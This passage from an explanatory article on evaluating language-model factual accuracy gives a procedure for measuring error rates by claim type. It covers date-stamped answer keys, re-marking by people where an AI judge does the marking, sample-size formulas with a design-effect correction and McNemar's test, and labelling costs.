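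Niwa and colleagues also sorted the questions by geography and by how quickly the answer could change. About 47% concerned Japan, and 46% had answers that could change over time. They don't give accuracy for these groups, so we can't tell whether the checkers did worse on changing facts. Stating the date made no significant difference for either model in the table.

Some numeric errors are easy for a checker to spot. *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text* (2026) found that models did relatively well on wrong digits, units and periods, probably because these errors often produce absurd values, such as a record body weight of 635 grams. A birthday that is off by one year, by contrast, doesn't look absurd. In *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (2026), recent models still had serious difficulty finding 4,123 errors in 973 financial documents.

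### Measuring errors by type on your own system

Published rates carry over so badly that anyone who needs error rates by type should measure them on their own system. A reasonable procedure is:

1. Take a random sample of real requests, and answer them with the same model, settings and documents that users get.
2. Split the answers into single claims and label the type of every claim, including the correct ones. Without the correct claims, you get only shares of errors.
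3. Decide on the tolerance and required precision for each type before marking anything, and put a date on each reference answer. In *When Benchmarks Age* (2025), larger Qwen models agreed more with current search results and less with outdated reference answers, so an old answer key can penalise a better model.
4. For each error, record what went wrong as well as the type. The categories in *Fin-RATE* (2026) are a good start for figures: precision, units, wrong period and wrong calculation.
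5. Count declined answers and outdated answers separately. *When Old Facts Return* (2026) counts an answer as outdated if it contains the old value but not the current one. This is quick, but it wrongly flags "Smith is no longer director", and a system can lower its count just by refusing more often.
6. If a model does the marking, have people re-mark a sample of each type, including claims that the model marked as correct.

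The last step matters because an AI judge can find about as many errors as people do while missing most errors of one type. In *CliniCIRCA* (2026), a study of timelines drawn from medical notes, people found 608 temporal errors and an AI judge found 602. But the judge missed 169 of the 175 errors in which a timeline gave a fact a more specific time than it should have. Its total was still close because it flagged errors elsewhere, including 200 that people had not marked.

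#### How many claims to check

Suppose you want to know whether dates are wrong 15% of the time and places 10% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of that size, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no gap, the number of claims you need of each type is

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[0.10(0.90)+0.15(0.85)]}{(0.15-0.10)^2} \approx 683$$

If you only want to know whether the error rate on dates exceeds a fixed limit of 10%, checking about 316 dates is enough to detect a true rate of 15%.

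The formula assumes independent claims. If each answer contributes *m* claims of a type, and their errors have a correlation of *r*, the result must be multiplied by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*. With three dates per answer and a correlation of 0.2, 683 becomes about 956. A simpler solution is to pick one date and one place at random from each of 683 answers, then compare dates with places using McNemar's test, which uses only the answers where one claim is right and the other wrong. *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails* (2026) uses the same test to compare models.

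Niwa and colleagues had three people mark each claim, which cost about $7.50 and took about nine minutes of labour in total. At that rate, marking 683 claims of each of four types would cost about $20,500 and take 410 hours. Using one person per claim would cut both figures to a third, but nobody else would be there to catch that person's mistakes.

Once you have the labels, you can also test whether claim type helps predict errors. You first ask the system each question again and rank the claims by risk, based on whether they change. You then add claim type to the ranking and see whether it finds more errors in answers you have set aside for testing. If it doesn't, it makes more sense to focus your checking on the claims that change.
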